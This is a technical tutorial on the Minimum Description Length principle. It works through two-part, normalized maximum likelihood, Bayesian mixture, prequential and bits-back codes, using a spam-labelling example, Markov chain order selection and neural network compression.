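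One can also minimise the average rounding loss instead of the worst one, as Wallace's school does and as Rissanen did in 1978 before he switched to the worst case. The spacing is then √(12/(nI)), or 0.44 here, which is close to the two-value grid. The average-case and worst-case spacings differ by a constant factor, and both shrink as 1/√n.

This rate has a statistical reason. *The Minimum Description Length Principle and Model Selection in Spectropolarimetry*, which applies MDL to measurements of polarised light, points out that there is no point in stating a parameter more precisely than its standard error. The standard error typically falls as 1/√n. For ten e-mails with 20% spam, it is about 0.13. Another ten from the same source could easily contain one or three spam messages, so a third decimal place would only reflect chance in this sample.

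At the best spacing, rounding costs at most 0.72 bits per parameter however large n is. Stating the parameter costs ½ log₂ n bits plus a constant that depends on I. Four times as much data halves the spacing and adds one bit. For a class with k parameters the total is therefore

−log₂ p(labels | θ̂) + (k/2) log₂ n + a constant,

where θ̂ is the maximum likelihood setting. A grid that contains every possible frequency has a spacing of 1/n and pays about twice as much, log₂(n+1) per parameter. With 60,000 cases that is 15.9 bits instead of 7.9. Roos reports that Rissanen later showed the (k/2) log₂ n term to be a lower bound for every universal code, for all but a negligible set of the distributions in the class. So no cleverer code can remove it in general, at least while k is fixed and n is large.

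### The Bayesian information criterion

Schwarz arrived at the same formula without using codes in 1978, the year of Rissanen's first MDL paper. He averaged the likelihood over all settings of the parameters, weighted by a prior distribution. With a lot of data, the likelihood is large only in a small region around θ̂, whose width shrinks as 1/√n in each of the k directions. The average is then about the maximum likelihood times n^(−k/2) times a constant, so minus its logarithm is about minus the log of the maximum likelihood, plus (k/2) log₂ n, plus a constant. Dropping the constant gives the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC. For the twenty e-mails, BIC is 20 bits with no parameters, 22.16 with one and 18.76 with two, so the class that uses the links again has the lowest total.

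Grünwald objects to equating BIC with MDL. BIC gives two classes with equally many parameters the same penalty, even if one of them can fit far more label patterns than the other, and he says it often does not work very well in practice. It also assumes that k stays fixed while n grows. He cites work by Foster and Stine showing that as k gets close to n, an extra parameter adds much less than ½ log₂ n bits. The class with a separate probability for each e-mail is an extreme case, where BIC's penalty for the twenty parameters is 43.2 bits, although 20 bits are enough to write down twenty values that are each 0 or 1.

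In *Asymptotically optimal model selection and neural nets*, Barron (1994) adapts the precision of each parameter, which gives a criterion with a constant charge per parameter instead of ½ log₂ n. For certain regular models, he obtains the best possible rates of convergence without knowing in advance which kind of function produced the data.

A constant number of bits per parameter can be enough. For example, a curve might be a sum of m terms with shrinking coefficients, where the j-th coefficient is m/j times its standard error. Stating the size of that coefficient to the precision of its standard error takes log₂(m/j) bits, so the first coefficient needs many bits and the last needs hardly any. The average over all m terms tends to 1.44 bits as m grows. More data would allow more terms, but the average would stay near 1.44 bits.

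The formula (k/2) log₂ n also assumes that different parameter settings give different distributions. Neural networks break this assumption, because many settings of the weights can compute the same function. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) construct a two-part code that gives a hypothesis a shorter codeword if a larger volume of weight settings comes close to it. The leading term of the extra length is then λ log n, where λ, the learning coefficient, describes how quickly that volume shrinks as the required match gets closer. For ordinary models λ is k/2. If one of two weights has no effect on the output, λ is 1/2 instead of 1, so the leading term halves.

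Urdshals and colleagues tested the idea on Pythia, a family of open language models, using models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. At many points during training, they looked for the coarsest grid on which they could store the weights without raising the loss by more than 0.5. The number of grid values rose linearly with the estimated λ over much of the training (R² of 0.98). This supports the link between λ and the bits a network needs, but nobody knows the true λ of models this large, and the estimates depend on the estimator's settings. The theorem assumes that the model class contains the true distribution, and it holds as n grows with the network fixed.

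### Choosing the order of a Markov chain

The charge matters most for nested classes. For example, an inbox receives a sequence of 100 e-mails, half of them spam, and the spam arrives in bursts. Of the 50 e-mails that come right after a spam message, 40 are spam, and of the 50 that come right after a normal one, 10 are. The receiver knows the labels of the three e-mails before the sequence.

Looking further back adds only small differences. Spam follows two normal messages 7 times out of 40, and it follows a spam message and then a normal one 3 times out of 10. The table compares Markov chains of four orders, first with ½ log₂ 100 = 3.32 bits for each parameter and then with Grünwald's count code, which uses log₂ 101 = 6.66 bits for each.

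| Order | Parameters | Label bits at the best fit | Total at 3.32 bits each | Total at 6.66 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100.00 | 103.32 | 106.66 |
| 1 | 2 | 72.19 | 78.84 | 85.51 |
| 2 | 4 | 71.03 | 84.32 | 97.66 |
| 3 | 8 | 68.94 | 95.51 | 122.20 |

The label bits fall in every row, and they can never rise as the order increases, because a chain of order 2 can copy any chain of order 1 by ignoring the older symbol. Maximum likelihood would therefore keep choosing higher orders until the chain had memorised the sequence. Going from order 0 to order 1 saves 27.81 bits and adds one parameter. Going to order 2 saves another 1.16 bits and adds two parameters, which take more than 1.16 bits to encode with either code. Encoding the order itself takes between 1 and 5 bits and doesn't change the result.

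In regular models, a parameter that describes nothing real still shortens the encoding of the data by about 0.72 bits on average, regardless of the sample size n. Encoding the parameter takes ½ log₂ n bits, so as n grows, a useless parameter becomes less likely to shorten the total code. A useful parameter shortens the encoding of the data by an amount proportional to n, which eventually exceeds ½ log₂ n.

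The same calculation works for choosing the degree of a polynomial or the width of a network. In *Applying MDL to Learning Best Model Granularity*, Gao, Li and Vitányi used it to choose how densely to sample points along a handwritten character, and how many hidden nodes to use in a small network that models a two-joint robot arm. Both times, the value with the shortest total description also performed best on unseen examples. These were small demonstrations, the first with a single person's handwriting, so we can't tell from them how often the method works.

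### Unequal codewords and penalties

So far every grid point in a class has had a codeword of the same length. If the lengths differ, the bits for the parameters act as a penalty on the fit, as in weight decay.

If the bell curve behind weight decay (a Gaussian distribution centred on zero) has standard deviation σ, and the grid has spacing δ, the codeword for a weight w takes

w²/(2σ² ln 2) + log₂(σ√(2π)/δ) bits.

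The second term is the same for every w. Minimising the total length therefore means minimising the training loss, summed over the cases in natural logarithms, plus w²/(2σ²) for each weight. A narrower bell curve makes the penalty stronger. The second term can be ignored only if the number of weights is fixed. With σ = 1 and δ = 1/4, even a weight of exactly zero takes 3.3 bits to encode. Comparing two architectures by their penalised losses alone leaves out this part of the code length.

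A Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides, gives a penalty of |w|/b nats, where b is its scale. This is the L1 or lasso penalty. For our e-mails, we again write each probability as 1/(1 + e^(−w)). With b = 1, the best setting moves from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.3, 0.7). Encoding the labels then takes 0.74 bits more, and encoding the two weights takes 1.56 bits fewer.

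If b is 1/3 or less, both weights are exactly zero and the hypothesis does not use the links. Near w = 0, moving a weight away from zero shortens the labels by 3 nats per unit of weight, but the penalty adds at least 3 nats per unit. The Gaussian penalty is flat at zero, so it shrinks these weights without making them exactly zero.

These formulas treat w as a real number, although only grid points have codewords. *Minimum Description Length Principle in Supervised Learning with Application to Lasso* (2016) addresses this with an explicit code. For p weights, it rounds each weight to a multiple of a fixed step size and uses log₂(4p) bits for every step away from zero, plus one bit overall. With p = 1,000, each step takes about 12 bits, and a weight of zero adds none.

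*Information Theoretic validity of Penalized Likelihood* (Barron, 2014) shows that a penalised loss is a valid code length if, for every possible dataset, its minimum is at least as long as the message from some two-part code, because it then also satisfies the Kraft inequality. It also shows that the L1 penalty meets this condition in Gaussian graphical models, which describe which variables are directly related. So a penalty must be large enough to count as a description length, and a very weak weight decay may fail the condition even if it is useful in practice.

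Since a code is a probability distribution, a code for parameters is also a prior distribution over them. Gao and colleagues take minus the logarithm of Bayes's rule and get the two-part sum, so the hypothesis with the shortest total has the highest posterior probability. On the four-value grid, each of the sixteen settings has a prior probability of 1/16. If the class with links and the class without parameters start out equally probable, the 0.92-bit difference between their totals makes (1/8, 7/8) about 1.9 times as probable as the hypothesis that each e-mail has a 50% chance of being spam.

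Lanterman warns that the match is exact only for discrete parameters. With continuous ones, the best grid spacing depends on the data, and so does the resulting prior, which makes the prior hard to make sense of. The most probable value also depends on how one writes the parameter. For the ten e-mails without a link, with a prior that is uniform in the probability θ, the posterior density is highest at θ = 0.2. If we express the same prior in terms of w, the posterior density is highest at the w that corresponds to θ = 0.25.

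A codeword describes a whole grid cell, so its length depends on the density times the cell's width. Wallace and Freeman's version of the two-part code, which Lanterman derives, makes the width proportional to 1/√I. This version gives about 0.227 on either scale.

### What a fixed code guarantees

The link class lost to the raw labels with the grid of 11 values but won with the grid of 4, although both codes are valid and the labels were the same. Grünwald sees this dependence on the choice of code as the main weakness of the two-part method. Once the hypothesis is fixed, there is one natural code for the labels, with lengths −log₂ p, but the hypothesis itself can have a long description under one code and a short one under another. Early MDL papers tried to remove the choice by looking for the code with the smallest worst-case total length, but this required a cumbersome division of the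 parameter space, which isn't always feasible. Yang and colleagues point to the same difficulty for neural networks, where the precision chosen for a very large number of weights changes the balance between the two parts of the code.

In the long run the choice of code matters less. Grünwald reports a consistency result for Markov chains, in which any code that stays the same for all sample sizes eventually leads MDL to the true chain, provided the code gives that chain a finite codeword.

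How much data MDL needs before it chooses the higher order depends on the code for the parameters. If each symbol in a sequence repeats the previous one with probability 0.55, a chain of order 1 saves only 0.0072 bits per symbol over a chain of order 0. MDL will typically choose order 1 after about 650 symbols if the additional parameter takes ½ log₂ n bits, and after about 1,450 if it takes log₂(n+1) bits. On a sequence of 1,000 symbols, the two codes would usually lead to different choices.

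The proviso about finite codewords also matters. If the true probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8, a sender who always uses the four-value grid will keep choosing (1/8, 7/8) and waste 0.03 bits per e-mail. A code that also states the precision can use finer grids as the data accumulate.

Barron and Cover (1991), in *Minimum complexity density estimation*, measure how quickly this happens with their index of resolvability. For each hypothesis q that has a codeword, they add the codeword's length, divided by n, to the average number of extra bits per case that q needs compared with the true distribution. The index is the smallest such sum. In our example, using the code that states d, it is 0.16 bits per e-mail for 20 e-mails, 0.025 for 200 and 0.006 for 2,000. The q with the smallest sum changes from (1/4, 3/4) to (3/16, 13/16) at about 765 e-mails.

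Barron and Cover prove that the index bounds how fast the chosen hypothesis approaches the true distribution. They also show that the method does nearly as well as if the subclass containing that distribution were known beforehand. At 20 e-mails, though, the codeword contributes 0.15 of the 0.16 bits, so the bound depends almost entirely on the choice of code.

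## Scoring a whole model class with one code

The three grids in the last section encoded the same twenty labels in 21.36, 19.08 and 16.64 bits, and there was no principled way to pick a grid before seeing the labels. Grünwald reports that Rissanen found a way around this in 1984 by not stating a hypothesis at all. The sender and receiver agree on one code for the whole model class, and the sender transmits only the labels. *Model Selection Based on Minimum Description Length* (Grünwald, 2000) calls the length of this message the stochastic complexity, defined as the shortest code length for the data "obtainable when the encoding is done with the help of class M". No code is shortest for every label pattern, so this definition needs a criterion for comparing codes.

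### Why a two-part message is longer than necessary

Suppose someone tosses a coin twice, and the sender and receiver use a grid with two values for the probability of heads, 1/4 and 3/4, each taking 1 bit to state. For two heads, the sender states 3/4 and then needs 0.83 bits for the tosses, 1.83 bits in total. Two tails also take 1.83 bits. One head and one tail, in either order, take 3.42 bits.

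Turning these lengths back into probabilities gives 9/32, 9/32, 3/32 and 3/32, which sum to 3/4. The Kraft inequality allows a sum of up to 1, so a quarter of the code space goes unused. For example, the code has a codeword for "the probability of heads is 1/4, and both tosses were heads", but a sender who wants a short message will never use it. Each sequence with one head and one tail has two equally long codewords, and the sender needs only one.

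A code for the class as a whole can give these unused codewords to the label patterns themselves, which makes every message shorter.

### Regret and its smallest worst case

The regret of a code on a set of labels is how many more bits it takes than the best hypothesis in the class, picked after seeing the labels. For the two tosses, if the class contains every probability of heads from 0 to 1, the best fit for two heads is a probability of 1, which takes 0 bits, and the best fit for one head and one tail is 1/2, which takes 2 bits.

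| Tosses | Best fit | Raw | Two-part code | NML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two heads | 0 | 2.00 | 1.83 | 1.32 |
| head, tail | 2 | 2.00 | 3.42 | 3.32 |
| tail, head | 2 | 2.00 | 3.42 | 3.32 |
| two tails | 0 | 2.00 | 1.83 | 1.32 |
| Largest regret | | 2.00 | 1.83 | 1.32 |

No code can have the lengths in the "best fit" column, because the corresponding probabilities are 1, 1/4, 1/4 and 1, which sum to 2.5 instead of at most 1. Dividing each probability by 2.5 gives 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, which sum to 1. This is the normalized maximum likelihood (NML) distribution, and its code lengths are in the last column. The division adds log₂ 2.5 ≈ 1.32 bits to the code length of every pattern, so the regret is 1.32 bits whichever pattern occurs.

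No code has a smaller worst-case regret than NML. Any other distribution over the four patterns also sums to at most 1, so it must give at least one pattern a lower probability than NML does, and on that pattern its regret is more than 1.32 bits. The same argument works for any class for which the sum of the maximum likelihoods is finite. Shtarkov published it in 1987, and according to Grünwald, Rissanen was the first to connect it with MDL, in 1996.

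For a general class, the NML length is, as before, the label bits at the best fit plus the logarithm of the sum over all label patterns. The second term, the parametric complexity, is also the regret. A code is universal for a class if its regret grows more slowly than the number of labels n, so that the extra bits per label go to zero. This property holds only relative to the class, so a code that is universal for coins can do very badly on a sequence that alternates strictly between heads and tails.

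The code is judged by its worst case rather than its average because an average needs a distribution to average over, and Rissanen did not want to assume that any true distribution exists (Myung, Navarro and Pitt, 2006, *Model Selection by Normalized Maximum Likelihood*). He also posed the problem with data drawn from whichever distribution makes the code's expected regret largest, and the solution is again NML.

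### The twenty e-mails without a grid

The running example has two groups of ten e-mails, each with its own probability of spam. To find the complexity for one group, we add up the best-fit probabilities of all 1,024 patterns of ten labels. Patterns with the same number of spam messages have the same best-fit probability, so we can group the sum into eleven terms, one for each number of spam messages from 0 to 10.

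| Spam among ten | Patterns | Best-fit probability of each | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.03874 | 0.387 |
| 2 | 45 | 0.00671 | 0.302 |
| 3 | 120 | 0.00222 | 0.267 |
| 4 | 210 | 0.00119 | 0.251 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.00098 | 0.246 |

The terms for counts 6 to 10 equal those for counts 4 to 0, so the whole sum is 2 × 2.207 + 0.246 = 4.66, and its logarithm is 2.22 bits. Myung and colleagues give the same sum for ten trials and show that the sums multiply for separate groups with separate parameters, so the complexities in bits add up. The link class therefore has a complexity of 4.44 bits, and its NML length for the twenty labels is 14.44 + 4.44 = 18.88 bits.

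| Model class | Label bits at the best fit | Parametric complexity | NML length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam has probability 1/2 for every e-mail | 20.00 | 0 | 20.00 |
| One probability for all e-mails | 20.00 | 2.65 | 22.65 |
| One probability for each input (link, no link) | 14.44 | 4.44 | 18.88 |
| A separate probability for each e-mail | 0 | 20.00 | 20.00 |

The class that uses the links gives the shortest code, and this time we didn't have to choose a grid. It beats the raw code by only 1.12 bits, which means that NML makes these labels about 2.2 times as probable under the link class as under the raw code. The 2 bits for naming one of the four classes would again undo the gain. In the last row, each e-mail's own parameter has a complexity of exactly 1 bit. In an earlier section we had to notice by hand that 1 bit was enough for a parameter that will only ever be 0 or 1.

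In the table, the equivalence with maximum likelihood holds within each row but not between rows, because the complexity differs from row to row. The class that memorises the labels has the best fit, but its NML code is only as short as sending the labels raw.

With more data, the same calculation can settle questions that people used to settle by eye. Myung and colleagues applied it to learning curves from people learning six ways to sort eight objects into two categories. From such curves, psychologists had long agreed that types 3, 4 and 5 are about equally hard and the others differ. Each curve had 16 points, and each point pooled 640 right-or-wrong answers. Giving every type its own curve fitted best, but grouping types 3, 4 and 5 together gave the shortest total description length, 14,834 nats against 14,861 for six separate curves. The grouping fitted 79 nats worse than the separate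 curves, but its complexity was 106 nats lower.

The sum in NML runs over all the data that could have occurred, so the complexity depends on how the data were to be collected. Myung and colleagues give the example of seven heads in ten tosses. If the plan was to toss ten times, the sum runs over sequences of ten tosses. If the plan was to stop at the seventh head, it runs over sequences that end at the seventh head, and the complexity changes, although both plans give the same maximum likelihood estimate. Wallace and Dowe criticise NML for this because many statisticians hold that the stopping plan should not matter once the data are in. The dispute was still open when Myung and colleagues wrote. The dispute hardly affects supervised learning, because the receiver already has the inputs. The number of e-mails and the presence of links are fixed, and only the labels vary.

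### What the complexity depends on

For a smooth class with k parameters and a large number n of cases, Rissanen's 1996 paper gives the approximation

complexity ≈ (k/2) log₂(n/2π) + log₂ ∫ √det I(θ) dθ.

Here I(θ) is the Fisher information, now a k × k matrix, and det is its determinant. Part of the formula is the (k/2) log₂ n from the two-part code, but the integral is new. It adds up, over all parameter settings, how quickly the distribution changes when the setting changes, so it is larger for a class whose parameters can produce many very different distributions. The result does not depend on how one writes the parameters, so it is the same whether the class of coins uses a probability θ or the weight w from the earlier examples.

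For a coin, the integral of 1/√(θ(1−θ)) over θ from 0 to 1 is π, and the formula simplifies to ½ log₂(πn/2).

| Tosses | Sum | Exact complexity | Approximation | ½ log₂ n alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.50 | 1.32 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 4.66 | 2.22 | 1.99 | 1.66 |
| 20 | 6.29 | 2.65 | 2.49 | 2.16 |
| 1,000 | 40.30 | 5.33 | 5.31 | 4.98 |

The approximation is 0.23 bits too low at ten tosses and 0.02 bits too low at a thousand. The cruder formula stays about a third of a bit or more below the exact value for any number of tosses. *Higher-order asymptotics for the parametric complexity* (Dowty, 2018) proves that the error shrinks as 1/n for many well-behaved families with continuous data, provided the best-fitting parameters stay away from the edge of their range. It also derives correction terms that help at small n. Coin tosses do not meet these conditions, and their error shrinks only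 as 1/√n, because the best-fitting probability of heads is exactly 1 for an all-heads sequence and exactly 0 for an all-tails sequence.

The approximation is accurate only when n is much larger than k. For the class with a separate probability for each e-mail, it gives 6.5 bits, but the true complexity is 20 bits. BIC, as we saw, overestimates the complexity.

Grünwald also interprets the number as the logarithm of how many distributions in the class one could tell apart using the data. Suppose a class contains only two coins, with probabilities of heads of 1/4 and 3/4. After one toss, the best-fitting coin gives the observed outcome a probability of 3/4, whether it is heads or tails, so the sum is 1.5. That is the number of coins, 2, minus the probability, 1/4 for each coin, that the toss points to the wrong one. After ten tosses the sum is 1.90, and it approaches 2 as more tosses make mistakes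 rarer. The complexity of the class then approaches 1 bit, the length of a codeword that names one of the two coins. By the same interpretation, the class of all coins, with any probability of heads from 0 to 1, contains about 4.66 distinguishable coins after ten tosses.

### Two parameters each, but not equally flexible

Counting parameters misses part of this, as an example from psychophysics shows. Stevens's model and Fechner's model both describe how the sensation y, such as perceived brightness, grows with the physical intensity x:

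Stevens: y = a xᵇ + noise

Fechner: y = a ln(x + b) + noise

Fechner's and Stevens's models both have two parameters, a and b. Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt, whose experiment Grünwald describes, generated many samples of four data points from Fechner's model with fixed parameter values and fitted both models to each sample. Stevens's model still fitted better in 67% of them. Its power curve can bend upwards or downwards depending on b, while Fechner's logarithmic curve with a positive a can only flatten out, so Stevens's model can fit more of the random variation in a small sample.

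Choosing by maximum likelihood would therefore have given the wrong answer two times out of three. BIC would have done no better, because its penalty is the same for both models. The Fisher-information term does differ between them, and Grünwald reports a difference of 3.804 in favour of Fechner's model, for noise with variance 1 and with b restricted to values below 3 in Stevens's model. The restriction matters because a wider parameter range makes the integral larger. NML removes the arbitrary grid, but someone still has to decide which parameter values belong to the class. This decision can change the result with four data points but seldom will with thousands, because the integral stays fixed while the difference in fit grows with n.

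A better criterion should recover the model that generated the data. Myung, Pitt and colleagues tested this in *The Use of MDL to Select among Computational Models of Cognition*, using two models of how people combine two cues, such as the sight and sound of a spoken syllable. The linear model averages the support from the two cues, so two cues of 0.9 give 0.9. The fuzzy logical model multiplies them and rescales, so the same cues give 0.99. The models have equally many parameters, but the fuzzy one contains about 6,248 times as many distinguishable distributions.

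When the linear model had generated the data and the sample size was 20, the fuzzy model fit better in 51% of trials. MDL, with the Fisher-information term included, selected the linear model every time. When the fuzzy model had generated the data, it always fit better, but MDL selected it in only 89% of trials. At a sample size of 150, MDL always selected the correct model, while the fuzzy model still fit better in 17% of trials with linear data. In the same paper, the results of selecting by fit and by MDL differed much less for two models of categorisation with almost equal complexity.

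### Averaging over the hypotheses

NML is one of several universal codes. Another, the Bayesian mixture code, gives each label pattern a weighted average of its probabilities under all the hypotheses in the class. The weights come from a prior distribution that both parties agree on beforehand.

With a finite list of hypotheses, the mixture code is never longer than the two-part code with the same prior, because it keeps every term of the weighted sum and the two-part code keeps only the largest. On the four-value grid, the mixture of the sixteen hypotheses takes 17.66 bits, compared with 19.08 for the two-part message. The hypothesis (3/8, 7/8), for example, also gives the observed labels a reasonable probability, which adds to the mixture's sum and shortens the code.

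The mixture also works without a grid. With a uniform prior, every probability of spam θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the ten e-mails without a link, two of them spam, the average of θ²(1−θ)⁸ over all θ is 1/495, so the code uses 8.95 bits. The group with links takes the same, so the total is 17.90 bits, about one bit less than NML.

How can a code beat the one with the smallest worst-case regret? Here are the regrets for a single group of ten.

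| Spam among ten | NML | Mixture, uniform prior | Mixture, Jeffreys' prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 10 | 2.22 | 3.46 | 2.50 |
| 2 or 8 | 2.22 | 1.73 | 2.04 |
| 5 | 2.22 | 1.44 | 2.02 |

The uniform mixture has a shorter codeword than NML for every pattern except two, all spam and no spam. NML gives those two patterns 43% of its total probability because the class can fit them perfectly. That is a large share to reserve for protection against two patterns out of 1,024. Someone who thinks extreme frequencies are unlikely would be right to prefer the uniform mixture, but someone who expects a spam filter's features to be nearly decisive would not.

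Jeffreys' prior, in the last column, has density proportional to √det I(θ). For a coin, it puts more weight near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior does. For a large class of regular models, as n grows, the mixture with this prior has the same approximate length as NML, including the integral. For the twenty e-mails, this mixture gives 18.51 bits, between the other two lengths.

### Predicting one label at a time

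The third kind of universal code, the prequential code, encodes each label with a model fitted to the earlier labels. It requires no sum over patterns or average over hypotheses. The receiver decodes the first label, fits the same model to it as the sender did, uses that model to decode the second, and so on. Both always have the same earlier labels, so the sender doesn't need to transmit any parameters. Dawid and Rissanen each developed the idea in 1984, and Dawid named it by combining "predictive" and "sequential".

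Fitting each model by maximum likelihood fails for class labels. If the first two e-mails are not spam, the estimated probability of spam is 0, which leaves no codeword for a third e-mail that is spam. Laplace's rule avoids this by adding one to the count of each label. After m e-mails, s of them spam, it predicts that the next one is spam with probability (s+1)/(m+2). Here is the rule applied to the ten e-mails without a link, in an order in which the third and eighth are spam.

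| E-mail | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 3/5 | 2/3 | 5/7 | 3/4 | 2/9 | 7/10 | 8/11 |
| Bits | 1.00 | 0.58 | 2.00 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 2.17 | 0.51 | 0.46 |

The product of these probabilities is 1/495, so the group takes 8.95 bits and the two groups together take 17.90. This is exactly the length of the mixture code with the uniform prior. The two lengths agree because any distribution over whole sequences is also a rule for predicting each label from the previous ones, and the uniform mixture is Laplace's rule. The mixture with Jeffreys' prior is the rule that adds half a label of each kind instead of a whole one. The order of the e-mails doesn't affect the code length under these two rules, though it does under most other prequential codes.

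The prequential code also shows why compression protects against overfitting. Maximum likelihood scores a class by how well its best hypothesis fits the same labels that were used to choose it. The prequential score tests the class on each label before using that label for fitting, so a class that only memorises gains nothing. For example, in the class with a separate probability for each e-mail, earlier labels don't help predict the next one, so Laplace's rule predicts 1/2 every time and the total is 20 bits.

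This code also uses about ½ log₂ n extra bits per parameter. An estimate from i labels is off by about its standard error, which adds about 1/(2i ln 2) bits to the encoding of the next label, by the rounding formula from the previous section. Summing over i from 1 to n gives roughly ½ log₂ n. To leading order, the extra bits due to poor early predictions equal the bits a two-part message uses to state the parameter.

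### Which code to use

All these codes have the same leading term, so the choice between them matters less as the data grow. Here are the totals with the proportions of spam unchanged.

| E-mails | Best fit | NML | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14.44 | 18.88 | 17.90 |
| 200 | 144.39 | 151.83 | 151.04 |
| 2,000 | 1,443.86 | 1,454.52 | 1,453.82 |

The difference between the two codes settles at about two thirds of a bit. When two classes are only a bit or two apart, as the link class and the raw code are at 20 e-mails, the choice of code can still determine which one is selected.

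NML is the natural choice when nobody wants to commit to a prior, the number of cases n is known and the sum is manageable. It can be computed quickly for coins and for labels with several categories. For logistic regression, which predicts a label from several inputs at once, Dowty points out that 100 cases already give 2¹⁰⁰ label patterns, about 10³⁰, so the sum has to be approximated. In some classes the sum is infinite, or so large that NML cannot shorten any message. NML probabilities also depend on n. For two tosses, NML gives two heads a probability of 0.400, but for three tosses, the probability that the first two are heads is 0.397. A sender who doesn't know when the data will end therefore cannot use NML directly.

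The mixture code suits data that keep arriving and is the better choice if there is real prior knowledge to put into the weights. However, its integral has a simple solution for coins but not for most models.

For a model that one can train but not analyse, the prequential code is often the only practical option, because it requires only fitting and predicting. This is why it comes up so often with neural networks. Its guarantees are weaker, though. Grünwald notes that the known proofs of its regret assume that a distribution in the class generated the data, while the formulas for NML and the mixture hold much more widely. Myung and colleagues mention work by Grünwald and de Rooij in which a misspecified class leads to quite different results. The derivation above suggests why, since it takes the size of the estimation error from the class itself. If the labels vary more or less than the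 class allows, the extra code length from the early predictions totals more or less than ½ log₂ n.

Grünwald and Roos describe newer codes for more specific problems. A complicated class often predicts worse than a simple one while data are scarce and better later, but its total code length still includes the early losses. One of the newer codes, the switch distribution, can start with the simple class and change to the complicated one partway, using a few extra bits to encode when the change happens. Grünwald and Roos say that it combines almost the best of BIC and of Akaike's criterion, AIC, whose penalty is 1.44 bits per parameter whatever the sample size. BIC is better at finding the true class if it is among the candidates, and AIC often predicts better if it is not. Another code, the RIPr code, is for hypothesis tests in which the null hypothesis is a whole family of distributions.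 Grünwald and Roos also report that a 2019 definition by Grünwald and Mehta covers NML, mixtures and two-part codes as special cases.

Ng and colleagues apply the NML idea to the single label of a new input. To avoid refitting the network for each possible label, they approximate the result with influence functions, which estimate how one more training case would change the fitted network. Suppose an eleventh e-mail with a link arrives in the running example. If it is spam, the best fit gives "spam" a probability of 9/11, and if it is not, the best fit gives "not spam" a probability of 3/11. These sum to 12/11, and dividing each by the sum gives 3/4 and 1/4. Maximum likelihood predicts spam with probability 0.8, while Laplace's rule also gives the more cautious 3/4.

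## Measuring how far a neural network compresses its labels

We could calculate every code length for the twenty e-mails exactly, but for a neural network we cannot sum over all label patterns or average over all weight settings. Instead, the sender can state the weights with no more precision than the labels justify, or leave them out and let the receiver learn them from labels that have already arrived. Either way the receiver can decode the message, so its length is an upper limit on the length of the shortest description of the labels. A long message may mean that the labels have little structure, or only that the code is poor.

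### Why 32 bits per weight is too many

As we saw for MNIST, storing a network's weights at 32 bits each can take far more bits than the raw labels. The same is true of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its 50,000 training labels take 166,000 bits without a model, which is enough to store only about 5,200 weights, with no bits left for the labels themselves.

Engineers shrink trained networks to fit on phones, mostly by deleting weights and rounding the rest. In the published results that Blier and Ollivier collected, the shrunken networks still took far too many bits to describe, more than 400,000 for MNIST and more than 14 million for CIFAR-10, not counting the labels. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) uses a current version of this approach. It rounds the parameters to a small set of values, packs them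 with a lossless compressor such as Brotli, and uses the length of the resulting binary string as the description length. This length is valid because the receiver can unpack the string and get exactly the same rounded parameters.

The sender can also train fewer numbers by restricting training to a random low-dimensional slice through the space of all weights, which the receiver can reproduce from a shared random seed. For LeNet, a small image classifier, 290 numbers are enough to classify 90% of MNIST digits correctly. At 32 bits each, they take 9,280 bits, about a twentieth of what the raw labels take. This count leaves out the bits needed to encode the labels given the network, which are not negligible when the network misclassifies one digit in ten.

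### Noisy weights and the bits-back argument

Hinton and van Camp called it "a terrible waste of bits" to state every weight with the same precision, because a network may predict just as well when some of its weights are only roughly right. They gave each weight a Gaussian distribution instead of a single value, and training adjusts both its mean and its standard deviation. A weight that matters little can have a wide distribution. The bits-back argument shows that this method takes fewer bits, even though there are now two numbers per weight.

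Let P be a distribution over the weights that both parties agree on beforehand (the prior), and let Q be the sender's distribution after training (the posterior).

1. The sender uses a string of random bits to draw one precise value w from Q, rounded to a very fine tolerance t.
2. The sender states w with a code based on P. This takes −log₂ t − log₂ P(w) bits, which is a lot because t is tiny.
3. The sender encodes the labels with the network that has the weights w.
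4. The receiver decodes the weights and then the labels. The receiver now has everything the sender trained on, runs the same training algorithm, and obtains Q.
5. From Q and w, the receiver works out which random bits led the sender to w. There are −log₂ t − log₂ Q(w) of them, and they count as a refund.

The refund is real only if the random bits are useful, for example, because they are part of another file that the sender wants to transmit anyway. The tolerance t cancels, so the weights have a net cost of log₂ (Q(w)/P(w)) bits. The average of this over draws from Q is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The expected length of the whole message is

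KL(posterior, prior) + expected label cost,

where the expected label cost is the average of −log₂ p(labels | inputs, w) over draws of w from Q. This is the variational code.

The four-value grid for the twenty e-mails gives a small example. For the ten e-mails without a link, the two-part message takes 2 bits to state the probability 1/8 and 7.54 bits for the labels, 9.54 in total. The value 3/8 fits almost as well, with 8.25 bits for the labels. If the sender tosses a fair coin to choose between the two values, stating the chosen value still takes 2 bits, and the labels take 7.90 bits on average. But once the receiver has the labels, they can tell from the chosen value how the coin fell, which recovers 1 bit. The net length is 8.90 bits, and both groups together take 17.80 bits instead of 19.08.

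The best possible Q would reduce the total to 17.66 bits, the length of the mixture code on this grid. In general, the variational code is longer than the mixture code by the divergence between Q and the exact Bayesian posterior.

For Gaussian weights, the KL term has a simple formula. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a trained weight has mean 1. The weight takes 10.0 bits to describe if its standard deviation is 0.001, 2.0 bits if it is 0.25, and 1.2 bits if it is 0.5. A weight whose distribution stays equal to the prior takes no bits, so a network with more weights than training cases can still have a short description.

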